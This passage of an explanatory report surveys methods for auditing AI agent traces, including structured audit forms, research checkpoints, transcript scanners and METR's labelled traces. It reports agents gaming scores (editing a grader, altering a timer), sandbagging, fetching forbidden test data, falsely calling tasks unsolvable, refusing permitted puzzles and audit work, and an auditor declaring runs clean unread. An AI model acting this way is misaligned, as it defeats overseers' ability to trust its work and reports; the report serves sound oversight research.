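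The evidence for LEDGER is two worked examples, both using GPT-5.5 in the coding agent Codex. In one, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed the tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and ran a further test. In its final message, the agent reported one passing run, whereas the graph showed the test of the main behaviour separately from the later test of the safeguard.

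The example shows how a reviewer could find out what "passing" covered. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the links are correct, whether rebuilding the graph produces the same links, or whether the graph helps reviewers catch more errors.

### A report form that a program can check

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) take a stricter approach in *EAIR*, requiring the auditor to fill in a fixed form. They study office work that several agents share. In one of their simulated workflows, customer-service agents each pay a customer within their own limits, but the total exceeds the company's cap. The auditor receives the messages, tool calls and results, along with the company's rules and documents. These include documents that no agent opened, so the auditor can tell whether information was missing or the agents ignored it.

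For each finding, the auditor must give:

- the point between agents or records where the failure arose;
- the first step that went wrong and the path from there to the harm;
- the harm itself;
- at least one piece of evidence, with a step number, a link in the graph of the run and an exact quote of up to 300 characters;
- the severity, the auditor's confidence and a plan for repair.

A program rejects the report if a required field is empty, a cited step doesn't exist, or a quote doesn't appear word for word in the cited step. It also rejects a report that lists no problems and gives no explanation. If the auditor suspects a failure but can't establish the harm, the finding remains a "lead".

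A citation resolves if the cited step exists and contains the quoted words. It supports the finding if those words, read in context, establish what the auditor claims. The program only compares text, so it can check whether a citation resolves but not whether it supports the finding. Suppose a message reads "The committee has not approved the discount", and an auditor claims that the committee approved it, quoting "approved the discount". The step exists and the quote is exact, so the program accepts the citation even though the full message contradicts the finding. Only a person or model that interprets the message can catch this, and either can make mistakes. EAIR therefore separately assesses whether the evidence supports the finding.

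Quotes are also weak evidence that something did not happen. In the date example, an auditor could quote the test run and the second edit, and both citations would resolve. But the finding that nobody tested version 2 depends on every entry after that edit. A program could search those entries if the form required a list of the commands that count as tests. Someone would still have to judge whether the list was complete.

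### Testing the form on 100 traces

Ma and colleagues tested the auditor on 100 traces, 20 from each of five simulated workflows. They designed each workflow to make a particular failure likely. These failures occurred in 44 traces, and the auditor's input did not identify those traces. The table compares four models that used the full form with one that wrote free text.

| Auditing model and report | Traces with the planted failure flagged (of 44) | Other traces with findings (of 56) | Findings whose citations all resolve |
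|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, form | 44 | 33 | 80 of 81 (99%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, form | 44 | 28 | 83 of 85 (98%) |
| Kimi K2.6, form | 41 | 22 | 70 of 73 (96%) |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning, form | 18 | 10 | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 43 | 42 | 42 of 87 (48%) |

The form made little difference to detection. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a risk in all 44 traces when it wrote free text, although the software that parsed its reports missed one because of an unusual heading. The form mainly made the evidence easier to look up. The free-text findings averaged about 11 quotes each, but only 46 of the 87 findings tied their evidence to identifiable steps. Many of the other quotes may have been genuine but hard to locate.

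The free-text auditor also lacked the tools for searching the run and couldn't check its report with the program before submitting it. The rise from 48% to 99% therefore reflects the combined effect of the form, the tools and the chance to correct bad citations.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the form, rather than the model, makes evidence checkable. That fits three of the models but not Grok, which had a lower share of citations that resolved and missed 26 of the 44 planted failures. Grok's own traces show that it sent commands to inspect the run, then declared the run clean before the output arrived. Yet 97 of its 100 reports followed the form. An auditor can therefore complete the form correctly without reading the trace, so an operator may need to keep the auditor's trace as well.

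### Findings on the other 56 traces

GPT-5.6 Sol filed findings on 33 of the 56 traces without the planted failure. Its false-positive rate would be 59% if all of these were false alarms, but some of the traces may contain other failures. The 33 include all 16 traces without the planted failure from a contract-review workflow in which the approver usually received no record of who had done the review.

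In another trace, an employee asked about a colleague's plans. The human-resources record listed only the colleague's current team, and the reply that reached the assistant was a fragment of code. But the assistant told the employee that human resources had confirmed the colleague's move to another team the following quarter. The trace counted as negative because the planted failure for this workflow, the release of confidential information, hadn't happened. The auditor still caught the assistant's confident claim, which had no evidence behind it.

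GPT-5 mini reviewed 37 of these findings and judged all of them supported. It also accepted all 73 such findings from two other versions of the auditor. It may have been right each time, but the test does not show that it would have rejected a bad finding, so it is uncertain how many of the findings were sound.

The researchers read 30 findings from a later set of 100 traces. They classified 14 as failures between agents with real consequences, 14 as operational faults and two as leads without an established harm. This suggests that most such findings describe real problems, though only about half were the kind of failure the auditor was meant to find. The paper reports no check by people outside the project.

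The later traces came from a test of whether the findings were specific enough to act on. For each workflow, Ma and colleagues gave one finding to a second agent, which changed the workflow, and a third agent reviewed the change. The planted failures then occurred in 3 of 100 new runs. But the new runs all used GPT-5.6 Sol, while the original runs used a mixture of models, so some of the improvement could be due to the model. The paper doesn't report matching runs of the unrepaired workflows.

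### Using a graph to save reading

EAIR's auditor also uses a graph, which an ordinary program builds from the order of interactions between agents, tools and documents. Ma and colleagues repeated the 100 audits with different versions of the graph to measure how much it helped.

| Graph | Planted failures found | Average input tokens per audit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 of 44 | 356,637 | 655 seconds |
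| Participants and links only | 44 of 44 | 278,635 | 482 seconds |
| With summaries and labels | 44 of 44 | 304,377 | 434 seconds |

The bare graph cut input tokens by 21.9% compared with no graph, probably because the auditor could go to the relevant steps without rereading long parts of the trace. Summaries and labels on matters such as permissions and sources added back some of those tokens. The auditor found all 44 planted failures with every version, so the test was too easy to determine whether a graph would help or hinder an auditor when failures are less obvious.

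Ma and colleagues also applied the auditor to 100 traces from an existing collection, covering seven systems in which several agents work together. It filed 29 findings, and all 95 pieces of evidence it cited could be found in the traces. In one coding run, an agent reported that it still had to install a library before it could run a test, but included the output it expected. The planning agent mistook this prediction for a real result and declared the patch verified. The researchers did not compare the findings with the collection's own labels, and the citations alone don't show how many of the 29 findings were right or what the auditor missed in the other 71 traces.

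## Audit agents in an automated research project

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how much the organisation of a record matters, using a harder test than EAIR's. They gave the same auditor the records of three research systems, including their own, DiscoveryAgent, which analyses a dataset over several rounds and saves its state after every step. Scientists can question an audit agent, an auditor with access to these records, between rounds or after the project ends.

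### What DiscoveryAgent saves

A project starts from a dataset and a short brief. In each round, a director agent tests one hypothesis by sending queries to other agents, which search the literature or write and run code. The usual limit was 10 queries per round in some projects and 25 in others. The software then merges the findings into a memory report, which the director receives at the start of the next round. A scientist can choose or rewrite the next hypothesis, or leave the choice to the system.

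The agent that runs the code returns only a short summary to the director. If the summary misstates a result, the mistake can enter the memory report and influence later rounds. Hirsch and colleagues found something similar in one of the deep-research systems they studied, where an invented claim passed from agent to agent. An auditor therefore needs the material the summaries are based on, which DiscoveryAgent keeps in three places.

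| Record | Contents | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Query checkpoint | The agents' conversations, interim results, the report so far and the settings, with a readable page for the query and its result | Why did the agent run this test? |
| Round files | The chosen hypothesis, the other candidates where there were any, a log, and the report before and after the memory update | Did a caveat disappear during the update? |
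| Code history | Saved versions of the code, data and figures, labelled by round and query | Which version of the code produced this figure? |

The shared labels let an auditor match what the director believed at a given moment with the files that existed then. In the earlier date function example, an agent edited its code after the last test. The labels would separate the tested version from the delivered one if the two versions came from different queries. If both came from the same query, the auditor might still have to work out their order from the details.

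### Reading the record or repeating the analysis

Audit agents come in two versions. The read-only version can open and search files and use shell commands, but it has no tools for editing files or fetching web pages. Queen and colleagues used this version in both their experiments and to help scientists choose hypotheses. The other version can also write and run code. It cannot change the original record, and it saves its work in a separate folder so nobody confuses its scripts with the research agent's.

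A read-only auditor can check whether a claim matches what the agent did, and sometimes whether the method made sense. In a project on immune cells, an audit revealed that DiscoveryAgent had identified paralogs (genes descended from copies of the same gene) by the first letters of their names. It had put all genes whose names start with "CD" in one family, although many are unrelated. The evidence was in the code, and the error undermined the conclusion of the whole round.

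Other weaknesses appear only when someone repeats the analysis. The same project identified "relay genes", which respond to and influence many other genes. DiscoveryAgent reported that these genes were especially likely to be suitable drug targets, but it had used several definitions of suitability. With the help of audit agents, the researchers repeated the analysis with one fixed definition and adjusted for how thoroughly scientists had annotated each gene. Well-studied genes tend to have more database entries of every kind, which can create a misleading association. After this correction, only the link with small-molecule drugs remained. An auditor who only compared the original claim with the trace would probably have found that they agreed.

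The project's main finding held up better when the analysis was repeated with fixed lists of disease genes. The odds that a relay gene was linked to autoimmune disease were 2.44 times those for other genes, compared with 2.91 times in the original analysis.

### Planting errors in research claims

To test the read-only auditor, Queen and colleagues used a task in which research systems build a program that sorts variable stars into seven types by their changes in brightness. They compared the records of three systems:

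- **DiscoveryAgent** had run 38 queries over four rounds and saved the checkpoints described above.
- **Kosmos**, which *Kosmos* (2025) presents as an AI scientist that cycles through literature search, hypotheses and data analysis, had produced 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files.
- **A general coding agent** had received a first prompt and a fixed number of follow-up prompts. It left one large folder of logs, code, data and figures.

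The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and used Claude models to corrupt 25 of them. They did this five times with different selections. The corruptions changed a number or a sample size, exaggerated an effect, removed a caveat or described a validation step that never happened. The auditor, a GPT-5.6 model, then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as a flag, so a program could score the results against the list of corrupted claims without another model's judgement.

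The score was again F1. In its formula, precision is the share of flagged claims that were really corrupted, and recall is the share of corrupted claims that the auditor flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 25 claims are corrupted, and an auditor flags 26 claims, including 24 of the corrupted ones. Its precision is 24/26, or 0.92, its recall is 24/25, or 0.96, and its F1 is 0.94. Because the F1 formula multiplies precision by recall, an auditor that flags almost nothing can't score high, even if all its flags are correct.

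As the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol scored an F1 of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records, or about two mistakes per set of 50 claims. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna did nearly as well. All three scored lower on the records of Kosmos and the coding agent, and the gap between Sol and the other two was wider there. A well-organised record may therefore matter most when the auditor is less capable.

When GPT-5.6 Sol had the reports but not the traces, its F1 was 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging all 50 claims in a set would have scored 0.67, because half of them were corrupted, so the low scores mean that the auditor flagged very few claims. If at least half of its flags were correct, it caught roughly two to six of the 25 corrupted claims in each set. Its judgement may still have been sound, because "uncertain" is a reasonable verdict on a plausible claim without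 evidence, but F1 counts that verdict as a miss when the claim is corrupted.

The drop is strong evidence that the auditor needed the traces. It is harder to explain why the auditor did better with DiscoveryAgent's traces than with the others. Each system had its own report, so the corrupted claims differed. Queen and colleagues had language models rate the difficulty of each corruption with the source system hidden, and the auditor's recall was still higher for DiscoveryAgent at the same level of difficulty. But the records also differed in size and in how many readable summaries they contained, and either difference could have helped the auditor independently of the checkpoint structure. Reorganising one system's files in several ways would separate these effects, but the researchers did not run such a test.

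The same team designed the system, the corruptions and the test. It took some sensible precautions, such as using the same auditor settings for every system, but an independent team might have chosen claims that were harder to check against DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints.

A planted error is also easier to recognise than many natural ones, because the record usually still contains the correct version. The paralog mistake, by contrast, was in the analysis itself, so a report that repeated it would have matched the trace. Queen and colleagues caution that the scores measure how well auditors find errors in traces, not whether the science is correct. The even split between sound and corrupted claims is also artificial. An auditor that wrongly flags one sound claim in 25 would raise about as many false flags as correct ones in a report with two errors among 50 claims.

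### How a disorganised record hides an error

The errors that GPT-5.6 Sol missed suggest which features of a record make errors hard to catch. In one case, the coding agent's original report had warned that the agent used the same validation data to choose its final model and to measure that model's performance. The corrupted version left out the warning, and all three auditors that checked it missed the omission.

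The warning mattered because choosing the best of many models favours those that were lucky on the validation data. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and chance shifts each measured score by about one percentage point. The best will typically score almost 82%, so reporting that score without a warning overstates the model's accuracy.

The coding agent's folder contained the evidence for the warning, but the evidence was spread over separate experiments. An auditor had to find which data the agent used to choose the model and which data it used for the final score, then notice that they were the same. Looking up the numbers in the report would not have helped, because none of them was wrong. A single record for the final model, listing the data behind each decision, would have made the overlap much easier to see.

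Duplicate records cause a different problem: an auditor looking for a score may find several plausible ones, and has to work out which belongs to the model in the report. In another corrupted claim from the same system, the scores for rare types of star were too high. Two of nine audits missed this because several summaries in the folder mixed results from different versions of the model.

In the Kosmos record, the researchers had changed the stated share of data available for one colour filter from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The obstacle was simpler here, as the dataset summary only pointed to another output that contained the correct figure. The other three auditors apparently didn't follow the pointer or didn't connect what they found with the claim.

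An operator can reduce these problems before an audit by having the agent attach the model version and data source to every score. Marking results as outdated when a newer version replaces them would also help. This is better than deleting them, because an auditor may need the old results to find out how many models the agent tried.

### Eight people review a paper with 36 errors

In a second experiment, Queen and colleagues tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. They used a project based on ProteinGym, a benchmark for predicting how small changes to a protein affect its function. After five rounds of research, audit agents wrote up the results in the style of an academic paper. Language models then proposed 75 errors to plant in the write-up. The researchers removed duplicates, easy errors, and errors too slight to find in the time available, which left 36.

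Eight people, randomly assigned to two groups of four, each had up to one hour to review the same corrupted paper. One group had the paper and the code, with keyword search but no AI tools. The other group also had the checkpoints and a read-only audit agent. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the reviewers' findings with the list of planted errors five times, without information about who had made each finding. Its matches were the same all five times for 53 of the 54 findings.

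| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Other findings per person | 5.00 | 4.75 |

The paper's headline claim is that scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as those without, an average of 3.50 each compared with 0.25. But the 0.25 represents a single error found by one person, and a second would have halved the ratio. With only four scientists in each group, the evidence would be only moderately strong even if everyone with audit agents had outscored everyone without them. If the agents made no difference, the four highest scorers would still all end up in the same group in 2 of 70 possible assignments, or about 3% of the time.

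More importantly, the groups differed in more than their access to an audit agent attached to checkpoints. People in the first group could not use an ordinary coding assistant, which many researchers would now use for such a review. They also lacked the agents' logs, and some of the planted errors may have been detectable only there. Removing the easy errors probably hurt this group more, since a person could have spotted those by reading the paper. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that AI help with a full record beats manual review within an hour, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the checkpoints. A third group, with a coding assistant and only the paper and code, would have helped answer that.

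Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found fewer than 10% of the 36 planted errors. An operator could not rely on an hour-long review like this to clear a paper.

The scoring also leaves 39 findings unexplained, 19 from the group with the audit agent and 20 from the group without it. They might be real flaws, which a paper written by agents could easily contain, or false alarms. The two groups made almost the same number of unexplained findings per person, so the audit agent's main measurable effect was to add correct findings. But if most of the unexplained findings were false alarms, the people responsible for the paper would still have spent much of their time investigating sound claims.

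In one session, an audit agent flagged a statistical inconsistency, and the reviewer pointed to a number that seemed to support the paper. The agent then recognised that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew its objection. The reviewer was right in this case, but a model that gives way too easily could also withdraw a valid finding. Reviewers should therefore ask for the evidence behind a withdrawal as well as behind a flag.

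### Tracing leaked test data to its source

The protein project also produced a serious natural error when DiscoveryAgent, in an autonomous run, downloaded test data from ProteinGym despite instructions to avoid it. Researchers keep test data away from a system while it builds a model so that the final score measures how well the model handles new cases. An audit agent noticed that the system was using stored predictions, traced them to the download and identified the round in which it happened.

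Queen and colleagues then blocked web addresses known to contain ProteinGym results, isolated the system's files more strictly, and restarted the project at round 6 from the checkpoint at the end of round 5. Later audits found no further access to the test data in the remaining rounds, and none in a separate version of the project that a scientist had guided.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint removed any influence the downloaded data had on the system's code, memory report and choice of hypotheses, while keeping five rounds of work. Deleting only the file would have left that influence in place. Choosing the checkpoint required knowing exactly when the leak occurred. A final score that looked too good might have raised suspicion, but it could not have shown which checkpoint was still clean.

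The later audits are only moderately reassuring, since an auditor that can find one download can still miss another. Blocking the addresses provides some protection that doesn't depend on the auditor, but only against sources the researchers already knew about.

The repair also affects how to read the benchmark results. Queen and colleagues excluded Kosmos from the protein comparison because its run had retrieved labels and scores from the internet. DiscoveryAgent had broken a similar rule, but its corrected run stayed in the comparison and ranked third of 113 methods. Checkpoints have the advantage of letting a system recover from a leak, but as a result the published ranking includes a second attempt by DiscoveryAgent but not by Kosmos.

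### When the numbers are right but the claim goes too far

The missing warning about validation data was hard to catch partly because every number could be checked and was correct. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) includes a financial auditing test that covers this kind of problem. The test uses TradeArena, a simulator that records what a trading agent observed, what it planned, how automatic risk checks changed the plan and which orders went through.

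In 500 calls, models review such records in standard, challenge, follow-up and adversarial tasks. The score depends partly on finding facts in the record, such as a decision that the risk checks changed, an order that delays or trading costs affected, or the command that produced a result. It also depends on judging what those facts can support. The model has to distinguish between evidence that comes only from an artificial stress test and evidence about realistic trading, and between a claim about how the software works and a scientific conclusion.

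Xue's trading results illustrate why an auditor needs both skills. In simulated markets, an agent returned an average of 46.8% without risk checks and 42.3% with them. Someone could cite these figures accurately and claim that removing the checks improves returns. But on five years of historical prices for an American share index and two cryptocurrencies, the agent returned 7.5% without the checks and 13.6% with them. An auditor who only looked up the simulated returns would pass the claim. To find that it is too broad, the auditor would also have to ask which markets it covers.

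TradeArena also uses a program to check for unsupported reasoning, meaning statements that conflict with the record or have no basis in it, such as a reference to company news when the prompt contained none. Over 52 decisions with the risk checks on, the program gave a high score for unsupported reasoning to 18 decisions by one model and 3 by another. Xue had no human labels to confirm these scores and treats them only as a check against the log.

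The risk checks were a poor substitute for checking the reasoning. For the first model, they intervened in 83% of the decisions with high scores and 91% of the rest. The checks limit the size of a trade but don't test whether the reason for it is true, so an operator who sees that an agent stayed within its trading limits learns little about whether its explanations had any support.

A false audit finding can cause harm if an agent acts on it. In another experiment, Xue gave three trading agents fabricated reports of repeated risk violations and heavy trading costs. Late in the run, all three planned smaller positions than they did with accurate reports, by about 3 percentage points of the portfolio for GPT-5.5, 10 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 13 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Returns were about 9 points worse for GPT and Claude, and slightly better for Gemini. Each model had only one run per type of report,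 so the differences in return may be due to chance. But all three agents became more cautious, which suggests that they gave the false reports some weight despite contrary evidence in their own records.

A scientist who guides DiscoveryAgent can check an audit finding before choosing the next hypothesis. If an operator instead sends findings straight back to the agent, a false alarm could change the rest of the project before anyone reviews it.

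## Scanning many runs and the cost of false alarms

An agent in regular use can finish thousands of runs a week, too many for anyone to question an audit agent about each one. The operator needs an automatic auditor that checks every trace and picks out the few that a person should read. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* says AI companies already do this with agents they use internally. Separate models review the traces and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers decide how serious it is. Most runs usually don't have the fault the auditor is looking for, so an auditor that wrongly flags only a small share of them can still produce more false alarms than real findings.

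### Building a scanner

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with the company Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that can analyse thousands of traces in parallel. The tool relies on scanners, functions that take a specific input from a trace and return a readable result (AISI, *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*). A scanner can be a plain text search or a prompt for a language model. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one in seven steps, which are to state the purpose, organise the traces, read some of them, narrow the question, write the scanner, check it against human labels and use the results.

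In the worked example, agents had done unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity puzzles. The researchers read some of the failed traces and found agents refusing to take key steps they called "too dangerous". The researchers then searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways.

Dubois and colleagues wrote a prompt that has a language model put each trace in one of four categories: no refusal, some refusal but real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal. The model reads the whole trace, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In tests on 10 traces and then 20, the scanner sometimes continued solving the puzzle instead of judging the trace, which clearer instructions can prevent. They also recommend asking the scanner for an explanation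 before the verdict and a citation of the relevant passage, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't there.

A researcher labelled the validation set by hand. On 400 traces, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 for this test, so it is unclear which model produced these results. The review also revealed agents that gave up early and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable. The researchers added this behaviour to the definition of avoidance and reran the scanner on the validation set.

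Revising the definition was sensible, but labels used to develop a scanner can no longer test it fairly, so an operator should set aside some labelled traces for a final check. Dubois and colleagues also advise repeating the validation whenever the model behind the scanner changes, because two models can apply the same definitions differently.

Refusals are fairly easy to detect because the agent often states them. It is harder to detect when a research agent gives a figure that it never found. Searching for "probably" would catch the heat-pump run, but only because the agent used that word. A program that looks for the final figure among the tool outputs would pass the run, because the calculator did return 12.59. The scanner has to trace the calculator's inputs back to a source. It also needs to separate guesses disclosed in the answer from guesses presented as fact.

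### What large scans have found

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early analysis of 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up on difficult tasks at a high rate, and about 30% of their messages included a statement that the task was unsolvable with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required a call in every turn. A pass rate counts the resulting failures like any others, even though they may be weak evidence of what the agent can do.

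Some failures come from the test environment rather than the agent, though someone who read a single failed run might well blame the model. In an early example from 2025, the research group Transluce analysed GPT-4o's runs on InterCode, a benchmark often used to assess cybersecurity risk. It used Docent, a system that summarises, groups and searches traces with language models, and found that the agent kept calling software packages that were missing from the test environment. Adding the packages raised the agent's solve rate from 68.6% to 78% and removed about 30% of the failures.

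Docent helps a person explore the traces. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also tests what it finds. Scout agents read a sample of traces and propose hypotheses, and investigator agents each test one hypothesis against every trace. For each finding, the report gives how common the pattern is and cites traces that contain it.

One of the paper's examples is about confident mistakes on Humanity's Last Exam. In 94 of 112 wrong runs that used Python, the code ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. Nineteen runs included a cross-check, but none revealed the mistake, because they tested only whether the calculation was consistent with itself. The pattern across all the runs suggests that asking the agent to check its arithmetic more often would not help, though an operator who saw only one such run might have tried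 that.

When experts used the system's reports to modify agents, the agents' performance improved by 30.4 percentage points over the unmodified versions, compared with 16.2 points for the best alternative system. This is good evidence that the reports are useful, but the frequencies in them could still be wrong, because a language model decides which traces fit the pattern and can make the same mistake in many of them.

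*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, points out that judges that read one trace at a time miss failures that emerge only when someone analyses several together. Judges can miss uncertainty in the same way. For example, an agent might give two analysts different figures for the heat pump market, each without a caveat, and a judge that read only one of the traces would not see the disagreement.

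### Testing auditors on METR's labelled traces

To measure how many faults an auditor catches, an operator needs traces whose faults are already known. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published such a collection, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 traces from 21 models working on software and research tasks.

The labels concern misconduct. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the task or the scoring instead of doing the work as intended. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.

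| Type of trace | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking that the agents did unprompted | 103 |
| Agents giving up unprompted with ample resources left | 32 |
| Other unprompted behaviour, such as hard-coded answers | 49 |
| Behaviour resembling sandbagging, which METR prompted | 1,505 |
| Sound runs that people reviewed | 1,014 |
| Runs presumed sound without a full review | 8,229 |

A trace can have several labels, so the rows overlap slightly. METR estimates that about 6% of the runs in the last row have the wrong label, and it left them out of its tests.

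METR split each trace into parts, repeated the first five messages in every part for context, and had a model score the behaviour from 0 to 10. It then compared auditors at a false-positive rate of 5%, which was roughly what its staff could handle during an evaluation. The best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

Hall and Thompson repeated the test with METR's prompt in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), in response to a real investigation in which METR had relied on AI agents to read more than a thousand traces. Their auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also used, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

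The improvement on reward hacking is encouraging but rests on few cases. With 103 examples, a detection rate of 87% has a margin of sampling error of about 6 points either way. METR has publicly released only 7,179 of the traces, so the two tests may not have covered the same runs. Detection of sandbagging seems to have changed little despite a year of better models.

Two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the traces. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept the original wording so that the results would be comparable. Software that counts findings may record a refused audit as a run with no findings, so an operator should list refused audits separately and send those traces to another model.

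### Which cases the auditors missed

Every auditor in the retest recognised a case in which OpenAI's o3 edited a scoring function to accept every answer. The agent had to build a system for solving a programming problem, and it noticed that it shared a software library with the grader. It also spelled out the effect of the edit in its reasoning.

Hall and Thompson report that trickier cases got past their auditors, but METR's tests show that an auditor can also overlook a blatant one. An agent that had to make code run faster changed the scoring program's clock so that the measured time was a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code even called this a "performance trick". The auditor, o4-mini, scored the run 0 and said the agent had improved the code by valid means without tampering with any timers.

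Sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate failure can look exactly like a real one. Auditors caught noticeably less sandbagging when METR hid the agents' reasoning. Their results for reward hacking hardly changed, but few of those runs had visible reasoning, so that comparison is weak. METR also warns that some sandbagging may leave no sign in the trace.

Even the 80% may be too optimistic. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or avoid them. Another model then edited the reasoning to hide the instruction, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". Most auditors should easily spot sabotage from a sentence like that, but an agent that really meant to fail might not write it.

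### Does the test tell us anything about uncertainty?

The detection rates do not apply to uncertain or poorly supported answers. Misconduct often leaves something definite in the trace, such as an altered clock or a stated intention. When evidence is weak, the sign is more often something missing, such as a second search or a source for the growth rate. An agent that guesses usually has no plan to deceive, so its reasoning may contain nothing incriminating.

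MALT's labels wouldn't be enough for an auditor of evidence, even where the two problems overlap. One agent wrote in its code that it would "simulate what we might find" and that a real implementation would search the web. An auditor would want to know whether invented search results reached the answer, but METR included the trace as an example of a model realising that it was in a test.

To measure how well an auditor detects thin evidence, someone would have to label a similar collection for unsupported claims. Whatever fault it looks for, an auditor can miss obvious cases, refuse the job, or do worse on subtle faults than on blatant ones. The value of its flags also depends heavily on how common the fault is.

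### Why rare faults produce mostly false alarms

Suppose an operator scans 10,000 runs, of which 2% have a certain fault. The auditor catches 95% of the faulty runs and has a false-positive rate of 5%. Of the 200 faulty runs it flags 190, and of the 9,800 sound runs it flags 490. Its precision is therefore 190 out of 680, or 28%. The general formula is

precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the base rate of the fault, *d* is the detection rate, or recall, and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table applies the same auditor to faults that are rarer or more common.

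| Base rate | Faulty runs | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| 2% | 200 | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

When the base rate rises from 0.2% to 2%, the flags include more real cases, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the runs are sound at either rate.

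The precision that an operator measures on a labelled set can therefore be badly misleading. If people label equal numbers of faulty and sound runs, an auditor with these error rates has a precision of 95% on that set but 28% in use, where faulty runs are rarer. METR likewise cautions that the frequency of labels in MALT does not show how often agents misbehave. An operator should measure the detection rate and the false-positive rate on the labelled set, then calculate precision using the base rate of faulty runs in ordinary use.

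Deliberate sabotage is presumably rare, but unsupported claims are common, at least in deep-research agents' reports. If half of an agent's reports contain at least one unsupported claim, false alarms are a minor problem. The operator's main task is then to sort through nearly 5,000 real findings, many of them trivial, for the ones that could change a decision.

Checking claims one by one also raises the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a report. If a sound report has 30 claims, and the auditor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. To keep the rate for whole reports at 5%, the auditor could wrongly flag only about one sound claim in 600. An operator who reads that an auditor has a "5% false-positive rate" should check whether the rate is per claim or per run.

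### Choosing a threshold

Many auditors return a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which a person reads the trace. Lowering it catches more faults but raises more false alarms. The invented figures below again assume 10,000 runs with 200 faults and 15 minutes to review each flagged run.

| Flag runs that score at least | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real cases | False alarms | Review time |
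|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60% | 0.5% | 120 | 49 | 42 hours |
| 7 | 80% | 1.5% | 160 | 147 | 77 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | 190 | 490 | 170 hours |
| 3 | 99% | 20% | 198 | 1,960 | 540 hours |

If the reviewers have 80 hours, the lowest threshold they can use is 7. METR similarly chose its 5% based on the number of flags its staff could review.

Whether 80 hours is enough depends on what a missed fault costs. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 adds 373 reviews and finds 30 more faults, at about €190 per extra fault if reviewers cost €60 an hour. Lowering it from 5 to 3 adds 1,478 reviews and finds only eight more, at about €2,800 each. If a missed fault costs €500 on average, the operator should use a threshold of 5 and find the extra reviewers. If the agent's answers go into contracts and a miss costs €10,000, even a threshold of 3 is worth the time.

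When the scores are calibrated probabilities, there is a shortcut. A run deserves a review if

probability of a fault > cost of a review / cost of a miss

If a review costs €15 and missing a faulty run costs €500, the operator should review every run with at least a 3% chance of being faulty, even though most of those reviews will find nothing.

Real scores may not allow such fine choices of threshold. METR found that its auditors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so moving the threshold from 7 to 5 would have changed little. Dubois and colleagues suggest running several models, or the same model several times, and combining the results, which gives a more graded score but costs more. Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. At a rate of 0.1%, an operator would expect one false alarm among MALT's 1,014 reviewed sound runs, and one false alarm more or fewer would double the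 estimated rate or reduce it to zero.

### Estimating how common a fault is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. This may seem odd, since both jobs use the same unreliable flags. The reason is that an operator who knows how often the auditor errs can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong:

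estimated fault rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

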